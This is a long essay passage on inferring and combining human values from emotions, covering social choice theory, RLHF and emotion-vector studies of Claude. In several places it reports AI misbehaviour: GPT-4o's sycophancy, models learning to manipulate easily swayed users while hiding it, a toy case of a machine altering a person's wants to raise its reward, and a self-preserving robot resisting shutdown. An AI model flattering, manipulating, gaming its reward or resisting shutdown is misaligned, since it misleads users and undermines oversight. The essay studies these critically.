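A simpler case can be worked out in full. Someone orders a salad. Suppose she either loves salad or is dieting, that the two are equally likely, and that a salad-lover and a dieter are equally likely to order one. The order leaves the probability that she is dieting at 0.5. Then she sighs. If a salad-lover sighs with probability 0.1 and a dieter with probability 0.7, Bayes' rule gives

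$$P(\text{dieting} \mid \text{sigh}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.35}{0.40} = 0.875$$

The sigh is informative because the two explanations predict different reactions to the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because a sigh is also behaviour, and the figures 0.1 and 0.7 assume that people tend to sigh when they go without something they like. But that assumption is modest, and most people share it.

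If she is dieting for a reason she would stand by on reflection, the salad accords with her values, and the sigh shows only that the salad is hard for her to choose. A machine that took the sigh as a sign of dissatisfaction might wrongly bring her chips next time. It could instead use the sigh as a reason to look for a salad she would enjoy more.

People often infer what someone wants from her emotional reactions. In 2018 Yang Wu and colleagues showed people a character's emotional reactions to events and asked what she had wanted and believed. People could work out what she wanted from her reaction to the outcome. To work out what she had believed, they often also needed to see her earlier reaction to the outcome she expected. If someone looks disappointed when she opens a parcel, she probably wanted something else, but only her earlier excitement shows that she thought she was getting it.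 The answers of a model based on Bayes' rule correlated with people's answers at 0.95 or higher.

Sean Dae Houlihan and colleagues (2023) modelled the opposite inference, from what people want to what they will feel. They used a British television game in which two players each secretly choose to split a jackpot or steal it. If both split, they share the money. If only one steals, he takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The model inferred from a player's choice how much he cared about money, fairness and his reputation. It then calculated appraisals, such as whether the result was better than he expected, and used these to predict 20 emotions, including guilt, envy and relief. Its predictions resembled those of human observers, but a version in which players cared only about money did worse. If a machine used such a model in reverse, to infer values from emotions, it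 could treat a winner's guilt as evidence that he cares about fairness.

Both studies concern what observers infer, and observers may share the same mistakes. Wu's character was fictional, so she had no real desires to check observers' answers against. Houlihan's group compared their model with observers' predictions rather than with what the players felt.

In their 2020 EMPATHIC study, Yuchen Cui and colleagues filmed people watching a simulated taxi that sometimes picked up passengers and sometimes hit obstacles. They trained a neural network to tell from the viewers' faces which events were better. The taxi then used viewers' live reactions to improve its driving, without anyone pressing a button or giving an instruction. The network could also evaluate a robot arm's attempts at a different task.

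Other researchers take the signal from the brain. Many have used the electrical activity that occurs when someone notices an error, usually to supplement or replace a reward that the agent seldom receives. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) uses functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which measures changes in blood oxygen by shining light into the head, to estimate an agent's performance from the brain activity of someone watching it. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses such signals to adjust a robot's rewards, its estimates of how good its actions are, and how much weight it gives to particular moments in training.

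In the taxi and fNIRS work, the researchers already knew what counted as good performance, so they could check the signals against it. There is no similar standard for checking a person's values. A robot can learn from an error signal that it has dropped a cup, but it would be much harder for it to learn from one whether its owner wants a robot to look after them at all.

### Rewarding a machine for good feelings

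Machines that read faces make many mistakes. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that people scowl only about a third of the time when they are angry, and also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Errors like these quickly reduce how much a machine can learn from a reaction. Suppose a machine detects 80% of sighs but also reports a sigh 30% of the time when there isn't one. It then reports a sigh from 65% of dieters and 35% of salad-lovers, so the probability that someone with a reported sigh is dieting is only 0.65, compared with 0.875 if the machine made no errors.

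Machines that read emotions accurately would raise a privacy problem, because they could reveal what people have not told anyone. The woman with the salad, for example, told nobody that she was dieting. People control their faces less well than their words, and they can hardly control their blood flow at all. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned systems that infer emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

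The greatest danger is when a machine's reward depends on a person's reaction, because the machine can then get more reward by changing the person. Russell gives the example of social media systems that maximise clicks. They get more clicks from predictable users, so they learn to make users more predictable. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even slight uncertainty about values can have this effect. Suppose a machine assigns 99% probability to the view that what counts is what a woman wants now, and 1% to the view that what counts is whatever she wants after the machine has changed her. Leaving her alone is worth 10. Making her crave something very easy to supply is worth 9.5 by her present values and 100 by her new ones. Changing her then has the higher expected value, since 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 10.4. A machine that judged its plans only by her present values would not change her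 wants in this example, but it might still take control of her decisions if she is bad at getting what she wants.

OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users talked to. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but it did well on the standard tests, users in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had made several changes at once, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

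Experiments suggest that the ratings could do this by themselves. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally, so an average over all users could hide the problem. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more, so training a model on those ratings would teach it to flatter.

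Flattery makes ratings less informative, as the button does in de Font-Reaulx's argument about wireheading. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. A thumbs-up then doubles the odds that an answer was good. If flattery raises both figures to 90%, a thumbs-up is no longer evidence that the answer was good. A machine that treated ratings only as evidence would have no reason to flatter, because flattery would make the evidence worse. RLHF instead trains the model to produce whatever earns a high score, and the reward model that gives the score may not have learned to discount flattery. Flattery would raise ratings less if developers asked users again a month later, when they had acted on the advice, but developers would then have to wait a month for every rating.

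## Combining the values of different people

Even if every rating were honest and well informed, developers would still be training one model on ratings from many people who want different things. A model that represented each person's values exactly would still need a way to choose an action when those values conflict.

### Why rankings are not enough

Suppose three nurses have to rank three uses for a ward's spare money. The first prefers beds to staff to food, the second prefers staff to food to beds, and the third prefers food to beds to staff. Two of the three prefer beds to staff, two prefer staff to food, and two prefer food to beds, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Nicolas de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

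In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other method would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out his five conditions, which all seem reasonable:

1. The method works whatever rankings people have.
2. It produces a complete ranking with no circles.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too.
4. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
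5. No single person always gets her way.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when two or more people rank three or more options. Majority voting between pairs fails only the second. The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda defended, fails the fourth. With four options, each voter gives 4 points to her favourite, 3 to the next, and so on. In the encyclopedia's example, 15 people vote and option *z* beats option *x* by 52 points to 51. One voter then moves *x* from second place to first and *z* from third to last. Now *x* wins by 52 to 51, although every voter still ranks *x* and *z* in the same order as before.

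That voter preferred *x* to *z* all along, so she would gain by submitting the second ranking even if it were false. The expressivist Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under every method of picking a single winner from three or more options, a voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking, unless one voter always decides the outcome.

### What strengths of preference add

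A ranking doesn't show how much someone prefers one option to another. The economist John Harsanyi measured this through gambles. Suppose a woman is indifferent between getting option B for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of her favourite option and a 20% chance of her least favourite. B is then worth 0.8 to her, on a scale where her least favourite option is 0 and her favourite is 1.

In 1955 Harsanyi proved that society must rank options by a weighted sum of their values to individuals if two assumptions hold. The first is that each person, and society as a whole, judges a gamble by its average value. The second is that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are.

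A simple case shows why the values add up. One coin toss gives Ann and Bob a benefit each on heads and nothing on tails. Another gives Ann her benefit on heads and Bob his on tails. Both people have a 50% chance either way, so both are indifferent, and society must be indifferent too. If *W* is how good an outcome is for society, and *W* is 0 when nobody benefits, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}W(\text{both}) = \tfrac{1}{2}W(\text{Ann}) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(\text{Bob})$$

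Benefiting both is therefore as good as the two separate benefits added together. Someone who cares about equality may reject the assumption behind this, because the first toss never leaves one person better off than the other. Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls also objected that choices between gambles reveal people's attitudes to risk, which may have no moral significance.

The theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person should get. Multiplying all of Ann's numbers by ten would leave her choices unchanged but give her ten times the influence. Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when we can measure how strongly each person prefers things but can't compare that strength between people. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) explains that adding up values requires comparing one person's gains with another's. The well-being version of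 Rawls's principle favours the worst-off person, so it requires comparing how well off people are. Either kind of comparison is enough to escape Arrow's result.

Suppose two people mildly favour A, with strength 1 each, and a third strongly favours B, with strength 5.

| Method | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2 | 1 | A |
| Adding strengths | 2 | 5 | B |
| Giving everyone the same range, from 0 to 1 | 2 | 1 | A |

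Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if utility means the satisfaction of preferences, we can compare people by giving everyone's utility the same range, though he doubted that this was the right comparison for morality. By this measure, a man who is happy with cheap food and a man who is happy only with caviar are equally well off when each gets what he likes.

With two options, the same-range method is a majority vote. A third option that everyone dreads can change the result. Suppose the first two people rate A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, while the third rates B at 10, A at 5 and C at 0. Everyone's ratings span the same range, and B wins by 28 to 25. If C drops out, A wins again, so the method fails Arrow's fourth condition.

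### Comparing feelings between people

Emotion might supply the missing scale for comparing different people's values, because feelings have intensity and people share much of their emotional biology. But the economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that nobody can observe what goes on in another person's mind, so "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people".

*Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) shows that better instruments wouldn't by themselves answer Robbins's objection to comparing utility between people. Suppose a brain scanner gives Ann and Bob the same reading of 5. They may feel the same, or Ann may feel ten times as much as Bob while her brain produces a tenth as much signal for the same feeling. Both descriptions fit every possible reading. We can use the scanner to compare their feelings only if we assume that everyone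 turns feeling into signals in the same way, and we can't test that assumption by taking more readings.

Harsanyi replied that if two people have similar preferences and reactions, it is bad science to suppose a hidden difference between them. List compares this to translation. No observation proves that another English speaker means "rabbit" by "rabbit" and not "undetached rabbit part", but people understand each other by choosing the simpler interpretation. Shared biology strengthens Harsanyi's reply, since similar nervous systems probably produce similar feelings. Shared biology helps less where people differ. Rutledge's model of happiness, for example, fits separate weights to each person, but measures them in points on that person's own rating scale.

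Ng (1997) argues that economists should rely on people's choices when these are enough and compare subjective happiness when they are not. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends measuring happiness in a unit that Francis Edgeworth proposed in the nineteenth century, the smallest increase a person can notice. But this again requires an assumption, that one person's smallest noticeable increase is equal to another's. If Ann can distinguish 100 steps between misery and bliss and Bob only 50, her range counts as twice his.

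People do compare how much others would benefit from something, as when they give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. Harsanyi thought such comparisons reasonably reliable for ordinary pleasures and misfortunes. He was less confident about people who claimed to love a very esoteric kind of abstract art, because he couldn't tell whether they enjoyed it or were deceiving themselves. Comparisons may also be less reliable in conflicts over religion or tradition.

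Machines also have trouble judging intensity. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several language models rate how strongly texts supported or opposed various values, on a scale from −10 to 10. A text's score flipped between support and opposition at a rate of 48%, which fell to 29% when the models ranked texts against each other instead. Rankings are therefore easier to obtain reliably, but they lack the information about intensity that Arrow's theorem makes necessary. These scores also measure how strongly a text expresses a value, which is easier to judge than how strongly its author feels.

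### Exaggeration, temperament and the utility monster

Adding up feelings rewards people who exaggerate. In the three-person example, the two supporters of A can each claim a strength of 3 and win by 6 to 5. The supporter of B can then claim 7. If the organisers cap claims at 10, everyone has a reason to claim 10, and the method turns into a majority vote.

Lehtinen argues in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* that strategic voting is beneficial if we judge the results by total well-being. A plausible reason is that voters more readily abandon a favourite with little chance of winning when they like the compromise almost as much, so their votes carry some information about how strongly they prefer one option to another.

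Honest people also differ in temperament. Suppose a sister who cries easily and a brother who rarely shows or feels strong emotion disagree about where to bury their mother. Adding up their feelings gives her more influence, though he may care just as much. Comparing each feeling with that person's usual range would correct this, but it would also treat the strongest whim of a man who has never cared deeply about anything as equal to another person's grief.

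In 1974 Robert Nozick described an imaginary creature, the utility monster, that gets far more out of everything than other people lose by giving it up. Suppose a village has 100 meals. If a villager loses 500 units of well-being by missing a meal and the monster gains 1,000 by eating it, total well-being is highest when the monster gets every meal and the villagers starve. Utilitarians can answer that no such creature exists and that each extra meal normally brings less benefit than the one before. But on List's argument, no observation could refute an ordinary-looking man's claim to be a utility monster.

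Giving everyone's utilities the same range stops the utility monster, but it can also give a slight inconvenience the same weight as agony. Rawls's rule stops the monster too, because the starving villagers are worse off than it is. But that rule might give all the resources to someone whom almost nothing can help.

### What the three claims imply

If values consist in dispositions to feel, combining different people's values means balancing their satisfactions and frustrations. A machine could still estimate how people would feel if they were rested and well informed. But it could not then discount a strong feeling on the grounds that the person didn't really value the thing. It would need a separate principle of fairness to keep the most excitable people from dominating the result.

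If feelings are evidence of values, some of them need discounting before the machine adds up people's preferences. Suppose the person who favours B does so mainly because of a false rumour that A is dangerous. Without the rumour, her strength of preference would be 1.5 instead of 5, and A would win by 2 to 1.5. But whoever adjusts her score has to decide that the rumour is false and that it accounts for 3.5 of the 5 points, which gives them a lot of power over the result. It would usually be safer to tell her the facts and ask her again.

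The causal claim has fewer consequences. It implies that a passing mood or a frightening story may change how someone votes, but it has no implications for how much each person's vote should count.

If values are separate from feeling, how strongly people feel may not matter at all. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in 1975 that a man's willingness to go hungry to build a monument to his god doesn't make his claim to help with the monument as strong as a claim to help with getting food would be. Kant would similarly say that duties don't get weaker when sympathy fades. These views avoid comparing feelings, but they still need a way to settle disagreements about which claims are stronger.

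### Disgust at harmless conduct

Suppose two men live together as a couple, and each would lose 100 units if they had to part. A thousand neighbours feel disgust of strength 1 at the thought of them. Adding strengths favours separation, by 1,000 to 200. A majority vote and the same-range method both favour it by 1,000 to 2.

Someone who thinks values consist in feelings can hope that the neighbours' disgust would disappear if they got to know the couple. It probably would for some, but not for all. Harsanyi later proposed excluding antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism or envy. Also excluding the neighbours' disgust gives the right answer here, but then something other than the strength of people's feelings determines what counts.

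Under the evidential claim, the neighbours' disgust could be evidence of two different things. It is weak evidence that the relationship is bad, because disgust protects people from disease and the couple threatens nobody's health. The neighbours should discount it as the diner discounted her disgust at ant larvae. But it may be accurate evidence of what the neighbours themselves value, since some of them would still disapprove on reflection. Even a machine that had learned everyone's values perfectly would therefore need a principle about whose business the relationship is.

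A right to decide one's own private life would protect the couple, but Sen showed in 1970 that such rights can conflict with Arrow's third condition. In his example, Lewd and Prude consider who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for Lewd to read it. If each has the final say about his own reading, Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above Prude reading it. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so the ranking is circular.

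One solution is to ignore people's preferences about other people's private lives, which would also exclude the neighbours' disgust. Other theorists reply that Sen misdescribed rights. On their view, a right lets Lewd choose what he reads but doesn't determine how society ranks the outcomes.

### Human feedback as a Borda count

Developers who train language models on human feedback already combine people's preferences, even if they haven't considered how. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the standard method ranks answers by a version of the Borda count. With enough data on randomly chosen pairs, an answer's score rises with the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer.

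Suppose two raters rank four answers A, B, C, D, and a third ranks them B, C, D, A. A beats every other answer by two votes to one, so its average share of the votes is 0.67. B loses to A but beats C and D unanimously, so its average is (0.33 + 1 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.78, and B wins. If the model had produced only A and B, A would have won. The number of answers a rater places between A and B is a crude measure of how strongly she prefers one to the other, but it depends on which answers the model wrote.

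Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer American students pay for college. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the information makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20% better off by 10. The average user gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of the comparisons favor responses without the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

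They also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data, because a student who badly needs the grant and one who is only mildly curious pick the same answer. They don't conclude that the strength of a preference should always count, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Their remedy is to train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, so developers can see where raters or criteria disagree. They tested this on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit a harmful answer, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. A model that judged each answer by the low end of its range did so 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts was only slightly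 lower than the standard model's, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%.

The comparison with voting is imperfect. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write a vast range of answers, and it changes as developers collect more ratings.

Combining judgements without regard to their context causes another problem. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that many methods can then violate Arrow's third condition, and treats this as a form of Simpson's paradox. Suppose people approve of answer A in 9 of 10 easy cases and 30 of 100 hard ones, and of answer B in 80 of 100 easy cases and 2 of 10 hard ones. A does better in both easy cases (90% to 80%) and hard ones (30% to 20%). But if we pool the cases, B appears far better, by 75% to 35%, because people mostly saw B in easy cases and A in hard ones.

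No method of combining people's preferences can correct mistakes about what the individuals prefer. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) makes this point about models of who should receive a kidney. It finds that discussing these decisions with people brings out parts of their reasoning that surveys often miss, and suggests combining such discussions with citizens' assemblies.

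### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, also start from conversation, but they ask people which values are wiser instead of how strongly they feel. They tried their method on 500 people chosen to represent the United States in age, sex and politics:

1. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.
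2. A chatbot asked what the participant would pay attention to when answering. It wrote the result on a "values card", which the participant could edit.
3. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser.
4. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. They then ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, which gives a value a high score if arrows lead to it from other values with high scores.

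The process typically took 15 minutes. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the arrows formed only one small circle. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented. The researchers also showed people their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair.

One participant first wrote that abortion was murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. The interview turned this into a card describing what the participant would attend to when advising her. Under the winning value in that part of the graph, "faith-anchored personal growth", the chatbot would consider the girl's own relationship with her faith and her conscience. Women who had considered an abortion most often described a value called "informed autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose to the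 top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes, which suggests that the method can detect relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance.

The moral graph gives no extra weight to people who feel more strongly, so people gain nothing by exaggerating their feelings. It also lets participants decide which reactions to discount. But GPT-4 wrote each story to make a change in values look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by showing some participants a story in which the values change in the opposite direction. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, so participants judged the values but not the behaviour of a chatbot that followed them.

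*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) presents the graph as a way to find a group's wisest values that, unlike voting, doesn't treat them as competing preferences. But Arrow's theorem applies to rankings by wisdom as well as by preference. The researchers ignored the arrows in any circle they found. Each arrow also records a majority's opinion, so a widely shared prejudice could distort the graph as it could distort Smith's impartial spectator. In the town that despises unmarried mothers, the mothers' experience would reach the top of the graph only if their neighbours already recognised it as wisdom.

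## Whether an AI needs emotions to hold human values

Knowing people's values is different from holding them. A machine could know exactly what everyone values and use that knowledge only to sell them things. Some researchers think an AI can hold human values only if it has emotions.

The claim that an AI needs emotions to hold human values could mean three things. The AI might need to model human emotions, as a machine does when it infers from a sigh that someone is dieting. It might need internal states that work like emotions. For example, a robot that stops its other tasks to look for a socket when its battery is low has a state that works a little like hunger, whether or not it feels hungry. Or the AI might need to feel something.

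The least controversial claim is that an AI needs to model human emotions. An AI that advises people has to know that a joke about a man's stammer will hurt him. But a program that can detect hurt in his voice has no reason to avoid hurting him unless it also gives his hurt weight when choosing what to do.

### The argument that caring requires affect

The case for giving machines feelings, or something close to them, usually depends on an argument about caring:

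1. An AI holds a value only if it cares about it, so that the value guides the AI when nobody has told it what to do.
2. People who lack the relevant affect know what is right but don't care about it.
3. They don't care because they lack the affect.
4. Whatever people need in order to care, an AI needs too.
5. So an AI needs affect to hold human values.

The first premise is reasonable. The psychologist Jonas Kaplan, interviewed in Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, points out that a model flexible enough to do useful things nobody anticipated can also cause unanticipated harm. Developers can't write a rule for every case.

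The human evidence gives the second premise some support. Most of that support comes from vmPFC patients, since psychopathy turned out to be a poor test. The man who visits his father every Sunday counts against the premise, because he acts on a value while feeling only boredom. The third premise is less secure, because vmPFC damage impairs more than feeling, and the other impairments could also explain the patients' conduct.

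No study of humans could establish the fourth premise. A woman who loses her sense of smell may not notice a gas leak, but a gas detector needs only a part that reacts to gas. Similarly, caring may require some state that ranks outcomes and moves the agent to act, but a value function can do that in a program that we have no reason to think feels anything. Defenders can answer that such a program pursues a number and doesn't really care. But if "care" means "feel concern", the conclusion is true by definition and no longer implies that an unfeeling machine would behave any worse.

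### Machines that share another's distress

In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore, Antonio Damasio and colleagues applied the argument to robots. They warned that engineers who teach machines only to recognise emotions and give sympathetic replies are building something like a sociopath. They proposed making machines vulnerable instead. Damasio and Kingson Man had suggested in 2019 that a robot could monitor variables that represent its own "health" and try to keep them in balance. This would give the robot the kind of stake in its own survival that Heylighen finds in organisms but not in language models. Damasio told Crable that an empathic AI has to treat whatever helps or hurts other people as though it were also happening to itself.

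*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tested this idea on simulated agents, in a set-up based on experiments where capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, can eat food or pass it to a partner that has no other way to get any. At each step without food, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy. The possessor tries to reduce its "drive", which is about 0.05 at high energy and 3 at low energy.

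If the possessor passes food while its own energy is high, its expected drive rises by 0.1 × 2.95 ≈ 0.3, and it gains nothing. Possessors therefore learned to keep nearly all the food, even when they could observe that the partner was low on energy. Yoshida and Man then added half the partner's drive to the possessor's own. Passing food to a partner with low energy now reduced the total by 0.5 × 2.95 ≈ 1.5, which outweighed the expected rise of 0.3, and possessors learned to share. Those that could also observe the partner's energy passed food when the partner needed it, while the others passed it more or less indiscriminately. In a further version, the possessor saw only the partner's outward expression, which it learned to interpret from how its own expression changed with its energy.

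The experiments illustrate that recognising a need doesn't by itself produce help. But the reward for possessors that only observed didn't depend on the partner, so they could hardly have learned to help. The experiments also don't show that a helper must be vulnerable. A designer could reward the possessor for the partner's energy and give it no energy of its own to protect, and it would then have even less reason to keep the food. Vulnerability carries a risk, because a machine with a stake in its own condition has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

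### A reward that outlasts the teacher

People learn much of what they care about from parents and teachers who later stop rewarding them for it. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) simulates this with an agent that moves around a small grid with obstacles. The agent loses 0.045 reward for each step forward, and a simulated caregiver gives it 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square. A route with four steps forward therefore gives a total reward of 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22. After the caregiver leaves, the same route gives −0.18, and an ordinary learner soon stops going to the square.

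Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave another agent an internal social reward model, a neural network that learns from the caregiver's past rewards to predict what she would give for each action. The agent's total reward is

$$U = R_e + P \cdot R_s + (1-P) \cdot R_i$$

Here $R_e$ is the reward from the environment, $R_s$ is the caregiver's reward, and $R_i$ is the prediction of the caregiver's reward. *P* is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 after she leaves. After she left, this agent kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. In another test, the caregiver rewarded the agent only in grids with one obstacle, and it then used its internal reward to learn its way around grids with five obstacles. The agent also learned to help another player. In one task, a boulder blocked that player's path to a goal, and the caregiver rewarded the agent only when the player reached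 the goal. The agent learned to move the boulder and kept doing so after the caregiver left.

The method depends on how well the agent has learned the caregiver's rewards. When the researchers trained the internal model on a twelfth of the data, the agent earned more and more internal reward after the caregiver left but reached the square less often, because it had found loops that the faulty model rewarded. The timing of rewards also matters. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that if the caregiver had rewarded moving the boulder instead, the agent would have learned to value moving boulders.

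The paper compares the agent's internal reward to the warm glow people get from helping, although nothing in the model represents a feeling. It also notes that this reward resembles the reward model in RLHF, which stands in for human raters. Developers therefore already use a version of this method, and the simulations suggest that it can preserve a value even without affect if the reward model is accurate enough.

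### Sympathy, approval and spite

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is looking for the brain mechanism that makes people nice to their friends and family, because engineers might be able to build something like it into AIs with a similar enough architecture. He suspects that a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a brain region that regulates basic drives, make other people's feelings rewarding or unpleasant to us. *Social drives 1* divides their effects into four rewards. Sympathy Reward makes a friend's happiness pleasant, and Approval Reward makes it pleasant when a friend thinks well of us. Schadenfreude Reward makes an enemy's misery pleasant, and Provocation Reward makes it pleasant to annoy an enemy. On Byrnes's account of valence, such rewards would help determine which thoughts a person acts on.

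If Byrnes is right, the same circuit produces compassion and spite, so an AI that copied it would get both. Engineers could leave out the two rewards for upsetting enemies, but the AI's sympathy would still be biased, because people feel more sympathy for friends than for strangers. A program that schedules operations shouldn't give some patients priority because it feels closer to them.

Sympathy doesn't always lead to help. Someone distressed by a beggar can relieve that distress by giving him money, crossing the road or deciding that beggars don't suffer much. A machine that shared people's distress could likewise reduce its own distress by learning to misread their faces.

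Rewarding a machine for approval has other drawbacks. Such a reward resembles the thumbs-up ratings that probably helped make GPT-4o flatter its users. It also tends to preserve a group's existing norms. In a discussion of *Social drives 2*, one reader observed that approval can keep people enforcing a norm but doesn't explain why they started, and that people punish even harmless offences such as wearing the wrong clothes. A machine rewarded for its neighbours' approval would learn to shun unmarried mothers in a town that despises them.

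Byrnes connects Approval Reward to AI alignment in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, but he says in the comments that he isn't offering it as a sure solution. Sympathetic people are usually safer to be around than people with no sympathy, so copying some human drives might still be wise. But designers would need a standard for choosing which drives to copy, and they couldn't get it from the drives themselves, since spite is as natural as compassion.

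### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Language models may have acquired something like emotions without anyone building them in. A model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic:

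1. They listed 171 words for emotions, including "blissful", "hostile" and "brooding".
2. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about characters who felt that emotion, without using the word or its synonyms.
3. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion.
4. They subtracted the average for all 171 emotions from each of these averages, then removed patterns that were also prominent in unemotional text.

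This produced one direction, or "emotion vector", for each word. These vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller and asked for advice, the "afraid" vector became more active as the researchers raised the stated dose from safe to dangerous and kept the rest of the message the same.

The researchers then tested whether the vectors were related to the model's preferences. They wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the activities in each pair, presented in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They used the answers to give each activity an Elo score, which is how chess players are rated from their wins and losses. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583.

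The more active the "blissful" vector was while the model read about an activity, the higher the activity's score tended to be (*r* = 0.71). For "hostile" the relationship was reversed (*r* = −0.74). To test whether the vectors influenced the model's choices, the researchers steered the model by adding one vector at a time to its activations while it read about activities from one half of the set. Strengthening "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would win about 77% of their contests after a rise of 212 points, and about 15% after a fall of 303. Across the 35 emotions tested this way, the more positively a vector had correlated with the scores, the more the scores rose when the researchers strengthened it (*r* = 0.85).

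Strengthening or weakening some of these states also changed how often the model misbehaved in tests.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. Several findings fit this comparison. The model used the same emotion vectors for the user, people in stories and the assistant it was playing. These vectors tracked the emotion relevant to the next few words rather than a lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" and stress that they don't imply that the model feels anything.

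### Replications on open models

Other researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, so they have repeated parts of the study on models that anyone can download. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, used Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, and found nearly the same correlations with preference (0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile"). But steering had almost no effect, and the small effect was in the wrong direction. Strengthening "content" lowered the scores of the steered activities by 4.6 points, and strengthening "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Only three of the 35 emotions moved preference in the expected direction.

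Hong attributes the reversal to safety training, suggesting that positive emotions made Llama reject harmful activities more strongly, which pulled the average down. He attributes the small effects to Llama's weaker preferences, since its scores covered a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's. But dividing 212 by 3.6 still leaves a shift of about 59 points, so the narrower range can't fully explain the small effects. Hong also steered at a single layer, whereas the original study steered at several, and that may have mattered more. The correlation between emotion concepts and preference has replicated better than the evidence that one causes the other.

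*Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, didn't repeat the preference experiment. It found that the model's emotion vectors differed most by whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. This was true at every depth it examined, and the difference accounted for 32 to 39% of the variation among the vectors. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with emotion vectors changed behaviour even in a model with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Having such vectors therefore doesn't require an advanced mind. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) warns that they may be ambiguous, because a model that merely recognised the word "rejected" could produce the same signal as one with a richer representation of a bad outcome.

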